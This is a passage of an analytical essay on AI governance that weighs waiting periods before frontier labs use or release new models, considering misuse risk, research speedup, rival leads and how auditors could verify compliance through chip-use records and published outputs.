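People who disagree about these rules often want similar things, but they make different guesses about misuse, the speed of AI research, how close rivals are, and what inspectors can verify.

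The choice between release and secrecy depends most on the risk of misuse. Lifland's low estimate of that risk for models like Mythos suggests that releasing them early would do little harm. Many of the insiders whom Mills describes don't believe their companies can safely release their newest models. Both could be right, since they are discussing different generations of models. Evidence about attacks that people have carried out with public models would help, but it is a poor guide to the risk from a much stronger model.

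If AI hardly speeds up research, keeping a new model out of research causes little delay and the internal lead stays small. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled suggests a middle case, in which a 14-day wait sets research back by days and a 90-day wait by weeks. In the forecast for 2029, a company could go through several generations of models in the time that Patel's rule would allow for one. People who expect that future reasonably care more about internal use than about release.

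How long a developer can wait depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is. Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A long wait therefore needs a law that binds all of them. Such a law can't bind Chinese developers, so without an agreement, the US lead over them limits how long the wait can be. People who think the lead is two years will see room for both Amodei's wait and Patel's, while those who think it is three months will see a reason either to hurry or, like Lifland, to negotiate.

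Even if everyone agreed on the rest, which rule is practical could depend on how easily it can be checked. A rule about purpose is especially hard to check, because an engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug in training software may be improving security, capability or both. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* addresses a similar difficulty in a plan to reserve a minimum share of computing power for safety. Outside auditors with extensive internal access would check how companies divided their chips. To avoid judging whether each project was really about safety, the auditors would require the company to publish all code and output from the reserved chips, with limited exceptions. A company would then gain little by hiding capability research there, because rivals could read it.

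A waiting period could borrow this idea by letting the company use the new model only for work it was willing to publish. If the work revealed security flaws that attackers could exploit, the company could show it to auditors instead. The auditors would still need a complete record of which model ran on which chips. OpenAI's Control Room already tracks every job that produces model output on its research computers, so at least one company has most of the record an auditor would need.
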